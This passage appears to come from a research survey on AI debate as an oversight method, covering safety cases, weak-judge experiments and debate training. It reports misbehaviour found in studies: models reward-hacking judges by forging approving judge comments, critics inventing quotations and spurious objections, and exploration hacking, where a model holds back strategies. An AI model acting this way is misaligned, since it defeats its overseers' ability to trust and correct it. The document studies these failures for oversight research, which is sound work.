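*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presented a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. The proposer breaks a claim into subclaims. The critic can then either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the proposer loses, or pick a subclaim to debate next.

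One example is a claim that holds if most papers in a field support it. If the proposer says that 50 out of 99 papers do, the critic can win by pointing out that a single mistake could reverse the result. If the proposer says that two thirds of the papers do, the critic picks one of those papers at random. If the overall claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers listed as supporting it must be wrong or must not really support it, so the critic has at least a one in four chance of picking one of them.

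Debate greatly reduces the work when arguments have several levels. An argument with three levels and 99 subclaims for every claim has 970,299 claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4 throughout, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, so about 190 debates would expose it with 95 percent probability. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a *black box*, which it can question but knows nothing else about.

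The new protocol's guarantee is more useful than that of prover-estimator debate to someone with a single plan to judge, because honesty is the best strategy on each question, whatever the other side does. Prover-estimator debate rewards honesty on average over many questions.

Neither protocol fixes the hospital's 100-step return, because the problem is in the plan, not in how people argue about it. Giving every step an independent fallback that is also 99 percent reliable would raise the chance of completing all 100 from 37 to about 99 percent. A debate that penalises fragile arguments would give the project manager a reason to add such fallbacks.

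### A safety case for an AI researcher

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent trained through debate. They imagine a company that uses a somewhat superhuman agent for AI research. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. The main danger they examine is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by inventing results. The company would have to defend four claims:

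1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the company is using the agent, because debates and retraining continue.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The claim about training could fail through *exploration hacking*, in which a system avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. A critic might, for example, hold back a type of objection to keep people from learning about it. Its scores would level off, and developers might think it had learned all it could. Buhl and colleagues ask for *exploration guarantees*, meaning evidence that the system isn't passing up strategies that would earn much higher rewards. One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against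 it. If the frozen debater's score hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to obtain robust guarantees, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists exploration hacking among its open problems.

The claim about wrong answers holds only if the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments, judges make no serious systematic errors, and people can establish the truth by arguing step by step. Buhl and colleagues doubt that step-by-step argument can always do this, because people know some things only from having seen many examples. They mention research taste and plans as likely cases. The better a plan's author is at judging what tends to go wrong, the less of that judgement they may be able to explain in a debate.

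The remaining two claims depend on single errors being tolerable. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in a run and one in 1,000 is bad, which gives two bad actions on average. If sabotage takes ten bad actions, it will rarely succeed. But if one is enough, and the errors are independent, there is an 86 percent chance of disaster. Buhl and colleagues make the harsher assumption that the agent's errors do as much damage as they can, so they confine it to an offline data centre and keep resetting it. Even so, they conclude that current techniques don't make the overall argument strong.

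### Plans that get only one try

Hospitals rarely replace their records systems. If an AI wrote the plan for launching a new one and the plan failed, developers could retrain the AI, but this would only help the next hospital. Buhl and colleagues say that two parts of their argument fail when a few errors can do great harm, because retraining comes too late and the errors that remain are no longer tolerable.

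A low error rate would still be a good reason to prefer this system's plan to one from a system with a worse record. It would be less reassuring if the system might behave well in training but make errors only when the stakes are high. Repeating the debate might not help either, because an argument that exploits a judge's blind spot could win every time.

Buhl and colleagues have early ideas for such cases. A system could propose many actions and debate them before anyone carries one out. Researchers might also find ways to bring out the circumstances in which a system would behave differently, and train it on those. Buhl and colleagues hope that carefully confined systems could help with this research before anyone has to rely on AI for decisions that allow no mistakes.

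The hospital can split its decision into stages by moving one ward first and agreeing in advance on what would stop the remaining moves. The board would then risk less at each stage, and the debate over the next ward could draw on what happened in the last one.

A method similar to debate is already used in mathematics, where arguments are easier to check. Li and colleagues report that large-scale training for mathematical reasoning has relied on one model to criticise a proof and another to criticise that criticism.

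## Adding a critic when the judge is the weaker model

The theory of debate assumes that debaters always find the best argument. Researchers working with real models have asked the more modest question of whether a weak judge assesses a stronger model's answer more accurately after hearing from a critic. Their early results were encouraging mainly when the judge could not see the evidence.

### Stories the judge could not read

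The first experiments used difficult questions about long stories. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people debate the answers in one or two turns, but this did not make the judges significantly more accurate, as Kenton and colleagues recount. A year later, Michael and colleagues had more success with skilled human debaters, but not when GPT-4 replaced them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that the judges in that study did worse with a lone adviser, often because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

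By 2024, AI debaters were good enough to help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two AI models read a science fiction story and argued over three rounds for different answers to a question about it. The judge read the arguments but not the story. Software marked the quotations that matched the text exactly, and the judge was told to trust only those.

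| What the judge had | AI judges, percent right | Human judges, percent right |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers | 48 | 60 |
| One adviser (consultancy) | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |

Khan and colleagues also had the models draft several arguments and use the most persuasive one. This made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate when they heard from only one adviser.

However, AI judges that could read the story were right 92.5 percent of the time. Two debaters who quote passages in support of opposite sides give the judge some of the missing text, which helps even if the judge gets no better at weighing arguments. Kenton and colleagues tried to separate the two effects with nine sets of questions, only some of which depended on a hidden article. With a hidden article, debate helped most judges, though reading the article helped more. With nothing hidden, as in mathematics,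 logic and science questions, judges somewhat weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing over answering alone. The weakest judge and a judge that was the same model as the debaters both did worse with a debate than without one.

Debate still beat consultancy on all nine sets. But the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which Kenton and colleagues admit probably made consultancy easy to beat. When the AI chose which answer to defend, judges in a debate caught its wrong choices far more often than judges with a lone adviser, but they were also somewhat more likely to reject a right answer.

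A hospital's board is between these situations because it can read the launch plan but has probably never opened the backup logs. A critic who quotes from the logs helps the board in the way Khan's debaters did. It is less clear from these experiments whether the board would benefit from a critic who only points out that two pages of the plan contradict each other.

### A critic who is free to agree

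Elasky and colleagues removed both of debate's advantages. Their judges could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, and no model had to defend a position it judged false. The proposer wrote a solution, and the critic stated whether it agreed and why. After two rounds of simultaneous statements from both, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic.

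One set of tasks had 976 programming contest problems, where a solution counted as correct if it passed hidden tests. The other had 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In these, the solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The gap between debater and judge could be large on the puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 percent by itself, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5 percent.

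Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by *macro-F1* because most of the proposers' answers were correct, so a judge that approved everything would look better than it was. F1 measures how well a judge uses one label, such as "correct":

F1 = 2h / (2h + m + f)

Here h is the number of answers that rightly received the label, m the number that should have received it but did not, and f the number that received it wrongly. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "wrong".

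Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that approves all 100 is right 80 percent of the time. Its F1 is 160/180, or 0.89, for "correct" and zero for "wrong", so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.44. Another judge approves 66 of the 80 correct answers and rejects 14 of the 20 wrong ones. It is also right 80 percent of the time, but its F1 values are 132/152 and 28/48, so its macro-F1 is 0.73.

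*When does debate help a weak judge?* (a summary by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, updated in June 2026) reports the following macro-F1 scores. Each row names the debaters' model first and the judge's second. Labels such as 122B give a model's size in billions of parameters.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
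| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points (hundredths of macro-F1) for the first three pairings and made no measurable difference for the other two, although the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash judged 120 answers and accepted 22 wrong ones after consultancy, compared with 10 after debate. Across the three pairings, the share of all answers that were wrongly accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while wrong rejections hardly changed.

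The size of the gain depended on how badly the judge did without a critic. The original instructions told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and work out their own tests, and the larger Qwen pairing's judge sometimes invented bugs in correct programs when following them. Simpler instructions improved its consultancy score and barely affected its debate score, which halved debate's advantage to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues regard this as the more reliable figure for that pairing. When they also replaced the judge with the same model as the debaters, the advantage fell to 1.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. They did not repeat the puzzles with simpler instructions.

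### When the judge uses the criticism

Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate works only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. All five critics were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but debate still failed in two pairings, where the critic was no better at checking than a judge that had read only the answer.

The judge also has to check the critic's claims rather than trust them. One programming problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected only totals below n, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the Qwen judge worked through the examples in the problem and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the correct limit, the judge made up a new test with three nodes, found that the program failed it, and rejected the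 program.

A critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The gpt-oss judge incorrectly wrote that the program had a special rule for zero and approved it with 99 percent confidence.

To see how common such behaviour was, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. Judges in the three successful pairings almost always did some checking of their own, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82 percent of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31 percent after debate, where it seems to have relied on the critic instead. No human verified these reviews, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

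The June update makes the second condition less certain. The judge in the larger Qwen pairing had a recall (roughly, the share of answers it labelled correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably err most on the hardest problems, which would explain part of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was often "just rubber stamping". Although the reviews had found it checking nearly everything, a judge can write out a page of calculations and still accept the critic's conclusion.

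Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so this study doesn't show whether meeting only one would be enough. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings. They recommend measuring the critic's advantage on a sample with known answers before relying on debate. A hospital has no such sample for next weekend's plan, but it could ask a prospective critic to review old plans whose problems are now known.

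### How much of this was debate?

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94 to 99 percent of cases. For the Claude pairing, a full debate cost about $1.55 per puzzle, compared with about $0.76 for a single critique. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect from holding three rounds instead of one.

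Discussions without a separate judge show a similar pattern. In *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), AI agents debated how to turn written business problems into mathematical ones. On one test, a single round raised their accuracy from 54.1 to 79.3 percent. Further rounds helped on some complex problems but could do harm on simpler ones. More discussion can also remove useful disagreement. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), six AI judges were unanimous in 55.4 percent of cases before they debated and in 95.3 percent after one round. A chair would have learned more about which cases were doubtful from the votes before the debate.

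These results weaken the case for a full debate when a judge needs a verdict on one finished answer, since one careful critique from an independent reviewer may do as well. But Elasky's proposers had little to add in a reply because everyone could already see the whole problem. Replies could matter more for plans, where the proposer may know facts that the plan leaves out, though none of these experiments tested that. Elasky and colleagues also leave open whether rebuttals help when developers train models through debate.

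A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments questioned whether this was debate at all, writing that if the critic may simply agree, "it just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with some extra help. The researcher also worried that macro-F1 favours debate because lone advisers make judges approve more answers. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format was not adversarial and said they wanted to test an adversarial one too. They also published plain accuracy figures, which showed that macro-F1 had exaggerated some of the gains but that accuracy still rose by 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points for the three successful pairings.

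Their new results on mathematics are a better reason for caution. The judge in the gpt-oss pairing, which had gained nothing on code, scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it read only the answer. Debate beat consultancy because the adviser's speeches in consultancy made the judge worse. A test of whether a critic helps should therefore also compare debate with a judge who reads only the plan.

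In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer 28 questions, including programming problems, grid puzzles and computer-checkable proofs. The model wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers then selected the solutions that a weaker judge rated highest and checked whether they were correct. This approximates training, which also favours whatever the judge rewards, but takes less compute.

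On the programming problems, when there was no critic, selecting more strictly for the judge's approval produced worse programs, because some wrong programs were very convincing. With a critic in the debate, stricter selection produced better programs. It made almost no difference whether the critic used an ordinary critique or the one most damaging to the proposer. Letting the proposer reply improved results further on programs and puzzles but worsened them on proofs.

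Arcadia Alignment's critics were forbidden to concede, so they attacked correct solutions too, which gave proposers more to correct. This may explain why the gain from replies seems to contradict Elasky's finding, but with only 28 questions, it remains a guess. The rule also hurt the critics. Because the models had to write without thinking privately first, a critic would often raise several supposed flaws and withdraw them one after another. By the time it found a real flaw, the judge had reason to distrust it.

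One of the group's examples of a successful critique contains a mistake. A program used a guessed formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. The critic tried three points in a row, starting from the middle, and said the true average was 4 while the formula gave 6. The judge then gave the program no chance of being correct. That verdict was right, but it relied on a false calculation. The true average is 5, because it takes one step to reach an end and four more on average to reach the other. A hospital that had to repair its plan, rather than just reject it, would need the right number.

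### Invented objections

Elasky and colleagues counted how often their critics objected to correct answers. These false alarms made up 0.8 to 1.7 percent of all the answers judged on puzzles, and 3.0 to 10.7 percent on code. Critics object to only a minority of answers, so false alarms were a much larger share of their objections, about 3 to 8 percent on puzzles and 15 to 33 percent on code. Elasky and colleagues think false alarms are more common on code because a faulty account of what a program does can look convincing to someone who isn't running it, while an invented rule for a puzzle soon conflicts with the examples. Claims about a launch plan are more like claims about code in this respect.

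The proposer's reply doesn't always correct a false alarm. One Qwen critic went through a correct program step by step but skipped a line that updates a counter. The proposer pointed out the skipped line, but the critic repeated its faulty account.

In these experiments, a judge heard the critic and decided the verdict. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (Parmar, Mehta et al., 2026) instead studied what happens when the proposer revises its proposal directly in response to criticism. The researchers, at Meta, had AI models clean up tables of data, with one model proposing and another criticising for up to three rounds.

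Criticism helped greatly in finding errors in a table. Claude 4 Sonnet's F1 for finding faulty cells rose from 0.191 to 0.465. The share of its reported errors that were real rose from 27.9 to 68.5 percent, so the critic reduced false alarms in this task. Gemini seemed to improve almost as much, but most of its original failures were badly formatted answers. When Parmar and colleagues gave it stricter formatting instructions, debate's advantage almost disappeared.

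The results were neutral to harmful when the models had to write a cleaning *workflow*, a sequence of operations that is more like a plan. Parmar and colleagues measured the share of operations that referred to columns that existed in the table, which fell from 0.912 to 0.785 for Qwen3 and from 0.800 to 0.645 for DeepSeek R1. Claude's score hardly changed, but it produced more perfect workflows (28 out of 50, up from 22) and also two complete failures, up from none. All four models' scores declined, though no single decline was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models had accepted invented objections and removed correct operations.

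Parmar and colleagues derived a condition for when criticism improves a proposal:

f × p_c / (1 − p_c) > p_g / (1 − p_g)

In this formula, p_g is the probability that the original proposal is right, p_c is the probability that the critic assesses it correctly, and f is the chance that the author can fix an error once the critic has found it. Suppose authors and critics are each right 80 percent of the time, and authors can fix half of the errors. Out of 100 proposals, 20 are wrong. The critic catches 16 of these, and the authors fix 8. But the critic also objects to 16 of the 80 good proposals, and authors who always accept the objection will spoil all 16, twice as many as they fixed. If only 30 of the 100 proposals had been right, the same authors and critic would have fixed 28 and spoiled 6.

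So a critic is most dangerous to a good plan when the plan's author accepts objections too easily. The hospital's project manager might respond to a mistaken warning about the backups by making an untested last-minute change. Parmar and colleagues reduced this danger by letting the critic run code on the data and telling the author to act only on objections that cited specific evidence. The resulting workflows were 5.3 percentage points better than those of a model working alone. Giving the author the same tools to check its own work did not produce this improvement, which suggests that the critic has to be separate.

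Evidence is less decisive when the two sides understand the task differently. In earlier debates about programs from the BigCodeBench set, Elasky and colleagues found that judges accepted 90 percent of the programs that failed the official tests, compared with 30 percent when the judges saw only the answer. They traced this largely to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, most often wording with more than one reasonable reading. One task asked for a list of the dates in a period, explicitly including both the first and last days. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters produced ten dates and the judge approved, but the test required nine.

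The researchers began using debate transcripts to find such tasks, reasoning that when two debaters both argue well and still disagree, the instructions may be at fault. A hospital could interpret its own disputes the same way. If the technician insists that a return by Monday is impossible and the project manager insists someone has already tested it, they may mean different things by "return".

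## Training AI systems through debate

The 2018 proposal was for a training method, and training tests a judge much harder than a single debate does. But in most of the experiments so far, researchers had finished models debate. Even Elasky and colleagues, who wanted to know whether a judge's verdicts could serve as training rewards, did not train any models on those verdicts.

### Learning what the judge gets wrong

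In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts at a task and receives a reward for each one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. If the task has a known answer, a program can calculate the reward. For a summary or a plan, developers may use another AI model as the judge, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

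Suppose an AI judge of hospital launch plans approves almost any plan that says an independent team has verified the fallback. The model being trained rarely writes this sentence at first, but it gets a high reward each time it does, so the sentence becomes more common until every plan contains it. The rewards rise but the plans don't improve, which is called *reward hacking*. In a debate, it can take the form of *judge hacking*, in which a participant wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. The model doesn't have to intend this, because training reinforces whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

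Researchers had trained debaters before. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that this training made judges more accurate, which earlier attempts had failed to achieve. But those debaters argued over two given answers to questions about stories, and had to defend the wrong one half the time. Such an experiment can show that judges choose better between answers, but not that a model learns to give better answers itself.

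### DeepMind's experiment

Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a single model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family learned both to solve competition mathematics problems as the proposer and to write short critiques of solutions as the critic. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether the proposer's final answer was right. Training never changed the judge, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

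The judge voted eight times on each debate, and each side's reward was its share of the votes. If six of the eight votes favoured the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Averaging the votes meant that a solution that usually convinced the judge earned a higher reward than one that did so half the time. The researchers had the true answers but used them only to measure progress.

They compared debate with training on the judge's votes without a critic, and with training on the true answers, which gives a rough upper limit. The table shows each method's highest accuracy on problems not used in training.

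| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

The researchers describe the gain from debate as 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 0.45

The gain is about two more correct answers per hundred problems. The percentage of the gap that debate closed also depends heavily on the single run with true answers. If that run had peaked one point higher, debate would have closed 37 percent of the gap, and if one point lower, 57 percent. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87 percent, but they admit this is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent.

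### Why the judge's reliability mattered more

The DeepMind researchers considered what happened after the peak more important than the peak itself. Without a critic, accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak. A developer without the true answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop training. Such a developer might therefore never achieve the 72.6 percent in the table.

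To track the judge, the researchers used the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c))

Here a is the number of right answers the judge approves, b the number of wrong answers it approves, c the number of right answers it rejects, and d the number of wrong answers it rejects.

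In an invented example, 70 of 100 solutions are right. Early in training, the judge approves 63 of these and 6 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.69. Later it approves 68 right solutions and 24 wrong ones. The share of solutions it approves has risen from 69 to 92 percent, but its MCC has dropped to 0.29. Someone who watched only the rewards would think training was going very well.

In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. The transcripts show some of the reasons. Without a critic, the proposer learned to write comments as if they came from the judge. About 90 percent of its solutions contained these comments 30 percent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 percent. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

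One problem was about a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and the eighth has been typed by lunchtime. The task was to count the orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters after lunch. The proposer assumed that the ninth letter would always come first in the afternoon, and answered 128. It added approving remarks from an imaginary judge and critic, and the phrase "Easy win". The judge accepted both the assumption and the answer. But the secretary might have typed the ninth letter before lunch, or it might arrive later in the afternoon, so the correct answer is 704.

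Tricks like these spread easily because they work on almost any problem, while a mathematical technique helps with only some. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the problems, the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than the ability to solve them. An AI that learns to reassure a board about one launch plan could probably reassure it about most others.

This may also explain why DeepMind's results differ from Arcadia Alignment's. Arcadia Alignment's simulated training gained almost nothing from strengthening the critic, but in DeepMind's preliminary experiments, a critic that did not learn alongside the proposer was no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment acknowledged that its method can't reveal tricks that a model learns on one question and uses on another. A fixed critic might catch ordinary errors but fail against a proposer that has been trained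 for weeks to get past it.

### A weaker judge and another round

The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words, so it could no longer solve most of the problems itself. This judge stayed reliable for longer when it saw a critique, and longer still when the proposer also rebutted the critique. With the rebuttal, the proposer became nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a single critique. A rebuttal didn't help the normal judge, because one critique was already enough to keep it reliable.

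The debates themselves were less impressive. With the weak judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the question. The proposer replied with bold type, capital letters and accusations of its own. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics with these rebuttals than without them. Even debates like these can therefore improve training, though they would probably not suit a hospital board.

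In another test, the researchers instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed, and once wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. Because wrong answers received less reward, it gradually learned to ignore the instruction, and its peak accuracy was close to normal. The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly mild, as the researchers say. A model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one that was only instructed to give wrong answers.

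### Why the critic needed a word limit

The successful debates all limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long answers. The DeepMind team's summary, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, adds that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. The critic has a natural advantage because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer has to prepare for any possible attack.

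A good critique can be short. In one debate, the proposer claimed to have found the smallest possible value of an expression. Within 100 words, the critic explained that the calculation relied on a number that the variables could never produce. The judge checked this and correctly rejected the answer.

Some flaws are hard to explain in 100 words. A critic of the hospital's plan could say that a shortage of printers might make a return to the old system dangerous, but probably couldn't support the claim with stock figures and timings. The researchers acknowledge that the limits may keep a critic from explaining subtle errors properly. They also believe that current models will learn to hack the judge unless something restrains them, so for now, relaxing the limits would allow fuller critiques that the judge can't be trusted to assess.

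### Critics that learned to object to everything

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts its results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained models to debate mathematics before a weaker judge. Their proposer became more accurate too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge became less reliable.

The judge in that experiment increasingly rejected correct solutions because the critic used very strong language to call them incomplete or inadequate. In a longer version with two speeches each, the critic learned to first agree that the solution looked correct, then denounce it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

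The proposer still improved because training can continue as long as the judge approves right answers more often than wrong ones. If a judge approves 30 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, a right answer earns three times as much reward on average. A board that relied on this judge's verdicts would be much worse off, because the judge would reject 70 percent of sound plans.

DeepMind's researchers think the problems were too easy. The model used by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of them and judge solutions well, so the team had limited its reasoning to weaken it. DeepMind used harder problems that left its model with plenty to learn in both roles. This explanation is plausible because if nearly every solution is right, a critic has few real flaws to find, and bluffing may be the only way to get more reward.

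But DeepMind also used more capable models and more thorough training, so its experiment can't isolate the effect of difficulty. Its critic also took over on hard problems when it had no word limit, so the limit seems at least as important as the difficulty. To find out, someone would have to train critics on easy and hard problems, with and without a word limit.

### Whether the critiques themselves improved

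DeepMind measured the proposer's answers and the judge's verdicts, but not the quality of the critiques. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored critiques directly in *Learning from Self-Debate*. Their training had no judge and no reward for winning. A model solved a mathematics problem several times, read two of its own solutions, which often disagreed, and then wrote a final answer. It received +1 if that answer was correct and −1 if it wasn't, so criticism was rewarded only when it led to a correct answer.

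Afterwards, the researchers had the model criticise competing solutions, and an AI grader scored the results out of 9. They compared the debate-trained model with a version trained on mathematics without the debates.

| Criterion | Maximum | Ordinary training | Self-debate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the real disagreement | 2 | 1.023 | 1.114 |
| Is correct | 3 | 0.777 | 0.878 |
| Points to specific steps | 2 | 0.687 | 0.905 |
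| Engages with the other solution | 2 | 0.684 | 0.841 |
| Total | 9 | 3.171 | 3.738 |

This is one of the few direct measurements of whether training through debate improves criticism. The total score rose on all four sets of problems, but the critiques were still poor, at 42 percent of the maximum compared with 35 percent before. The largest gain was in specificity. Correctness rose by only 0.1 points out of 3 and hardly changed on one set of difficult competition problems. A specific critique that points to the wrong step may be more misleading than a vague one, and an AI grader could also score detailed critiques too highly. The model had only four billion parameters, so larger ones may respond differently.

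Liu and colleagues also tested the trained models on summarizing news, a task with no single correct answer. The summaries overlapped less with the reference versions after each round of debate, however the model had been trained. Overlap is a crude measure of quality, but this result gives little reason to expect that skills learned on mathematics will transfer to plans.

### What such a critic would do to a sound plan

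Suppose the hospital's launch plan is sound, and its critic's score is the share of votes against the plan. If the critic admits that it found nothing wrong and the judge agrees, the critic scores zero. If it invents an objection that wins two of the eight votes, it scores 0.25. Training will therefore favour the invented objection, even though the plan still wins the debate.

DeepMind usually instructed its critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training the critic often did so, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved just like critics that had been told to argue against every solution. It learned to point out steps that the proposer had actually skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of problems.

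In one debate, the proposer had correctly found both solutions to a problem about a sequence of numbers. The critic claimed that the proposer's treatment of a special case was contradictory and that other solutions might exist. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection. If a critic told a hospital board that technicians had tested the backups on the wrong data, the board couldn't check the claim by reasoning alone and would have to find the technicians and ask them.

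In its summary, the DeepMind team compares the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer. The critic may lie, the team says, as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers, because developers use only those answers after training. But the board already has a plan and wants the critic to tell it what is wrong with that plan, so a critic trained to win would be a poor choice.

The training could also lead proposers to write vaguer plans. Proposers can make a plan harder to attack by promising less, whereas a mathematics solution has to end in a definite answer. For example, a critic would find little to refute in "Staff will return to the old system as soon as practicable", but the nurses would get little guidance from it. Human debaters in Barnes and Christiano's tests avoided precise answers for similar reasons.

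One alternative is to reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, whichever side that favours. DeepMind tried this using the true answers. The model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge was too hard to sway or its votes were too erratic. The method also needs known answers, which few plans have.

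Developers could instead penalize the critic for objections that turn out to be false. If a bluff gains an average reward of 0.25 and someone checks half of all objections afterwards, a penalty of more than 0.5 would make the expected reward for bluffing negative. These checks are possible for some claims, such as whether technicians ever tested the backups. But the penalty would also discourage the critic from raising a serious flaw when it is unsure the flaw exists, even though the board would want to hear about it before Monday.

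## Human judges who start with the wrong belief

A hospital board that approved its launch plan months ago will probably still believe in the plan when a critic attacks it. Two studies recorded what people believed before an AI debate and checked whether the debate made their beliefs more accurate.

### Ten technologies, one debate per person

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. Each of the 507 participants first chose between two general beliefs, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. Participants then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. For supersonic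 aircraft, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, restricting an existing market, and the other was that it funded exploratory research and lost interest when the idea proved unviable.

Participants in the main debate condition then read three rounds of argument between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy defended one statement in at most 100 words per round. Participants chose again after the debate. Other participants went through consultancy with a single copy.

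The debaters also had to stay consistent with the general belief behind their statement, so they couldn't both end up arguing for the truth in different words. One debater pointed out that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976, while the other claimed that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." This rule may have made some false cases easier to spot than a project manager's honest mistake about the backups would be.

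### From 41 to 58 percent

Carro and colleagues wanted roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs, so that they could see how often debate corrected people and how often it misled them. Judges started below 50 percent on the specific statements, which the researchers had not intended, because the false statements were written to be plausible and consistent with the false general beliefs, and so appealed to people who held those beliefs. The table shows the percentage of judges who chose the true specific statement.

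| General belief at the start | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 61.7 | 70.2 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| Wrong | 20.0 | 44.4 | 37.5 | 34.4 |
| All | 41.3 | 57.6 | 51.3 | 48.8 |

The debate columns cover 92 of the 507 participants. Of the 54 who started with the wrong statement, 19 switched to the right one, while 4 of the other 38 switched to the wrong one. This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). With consultancy, 41 percent of those who started wrong and 44 percent of those who started right changed their minds, roughly as expected if people follow an adviser that is right half the time. The average confidence of participants still rose by 16 points after consultancy, compared with 10 points after a debate.

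A score of 57.6 percent is an improvement but still not reliable. Guessing would give 50 percent, which is within the margin of error of about 47 to 68 percent for a sample of only 92 people. The difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also be chance, so the direction in which people changed their minds is better evidence for debate. A developer could still train a model on thousands of verdicts, but the hospital's board has only one verdict to rely on.

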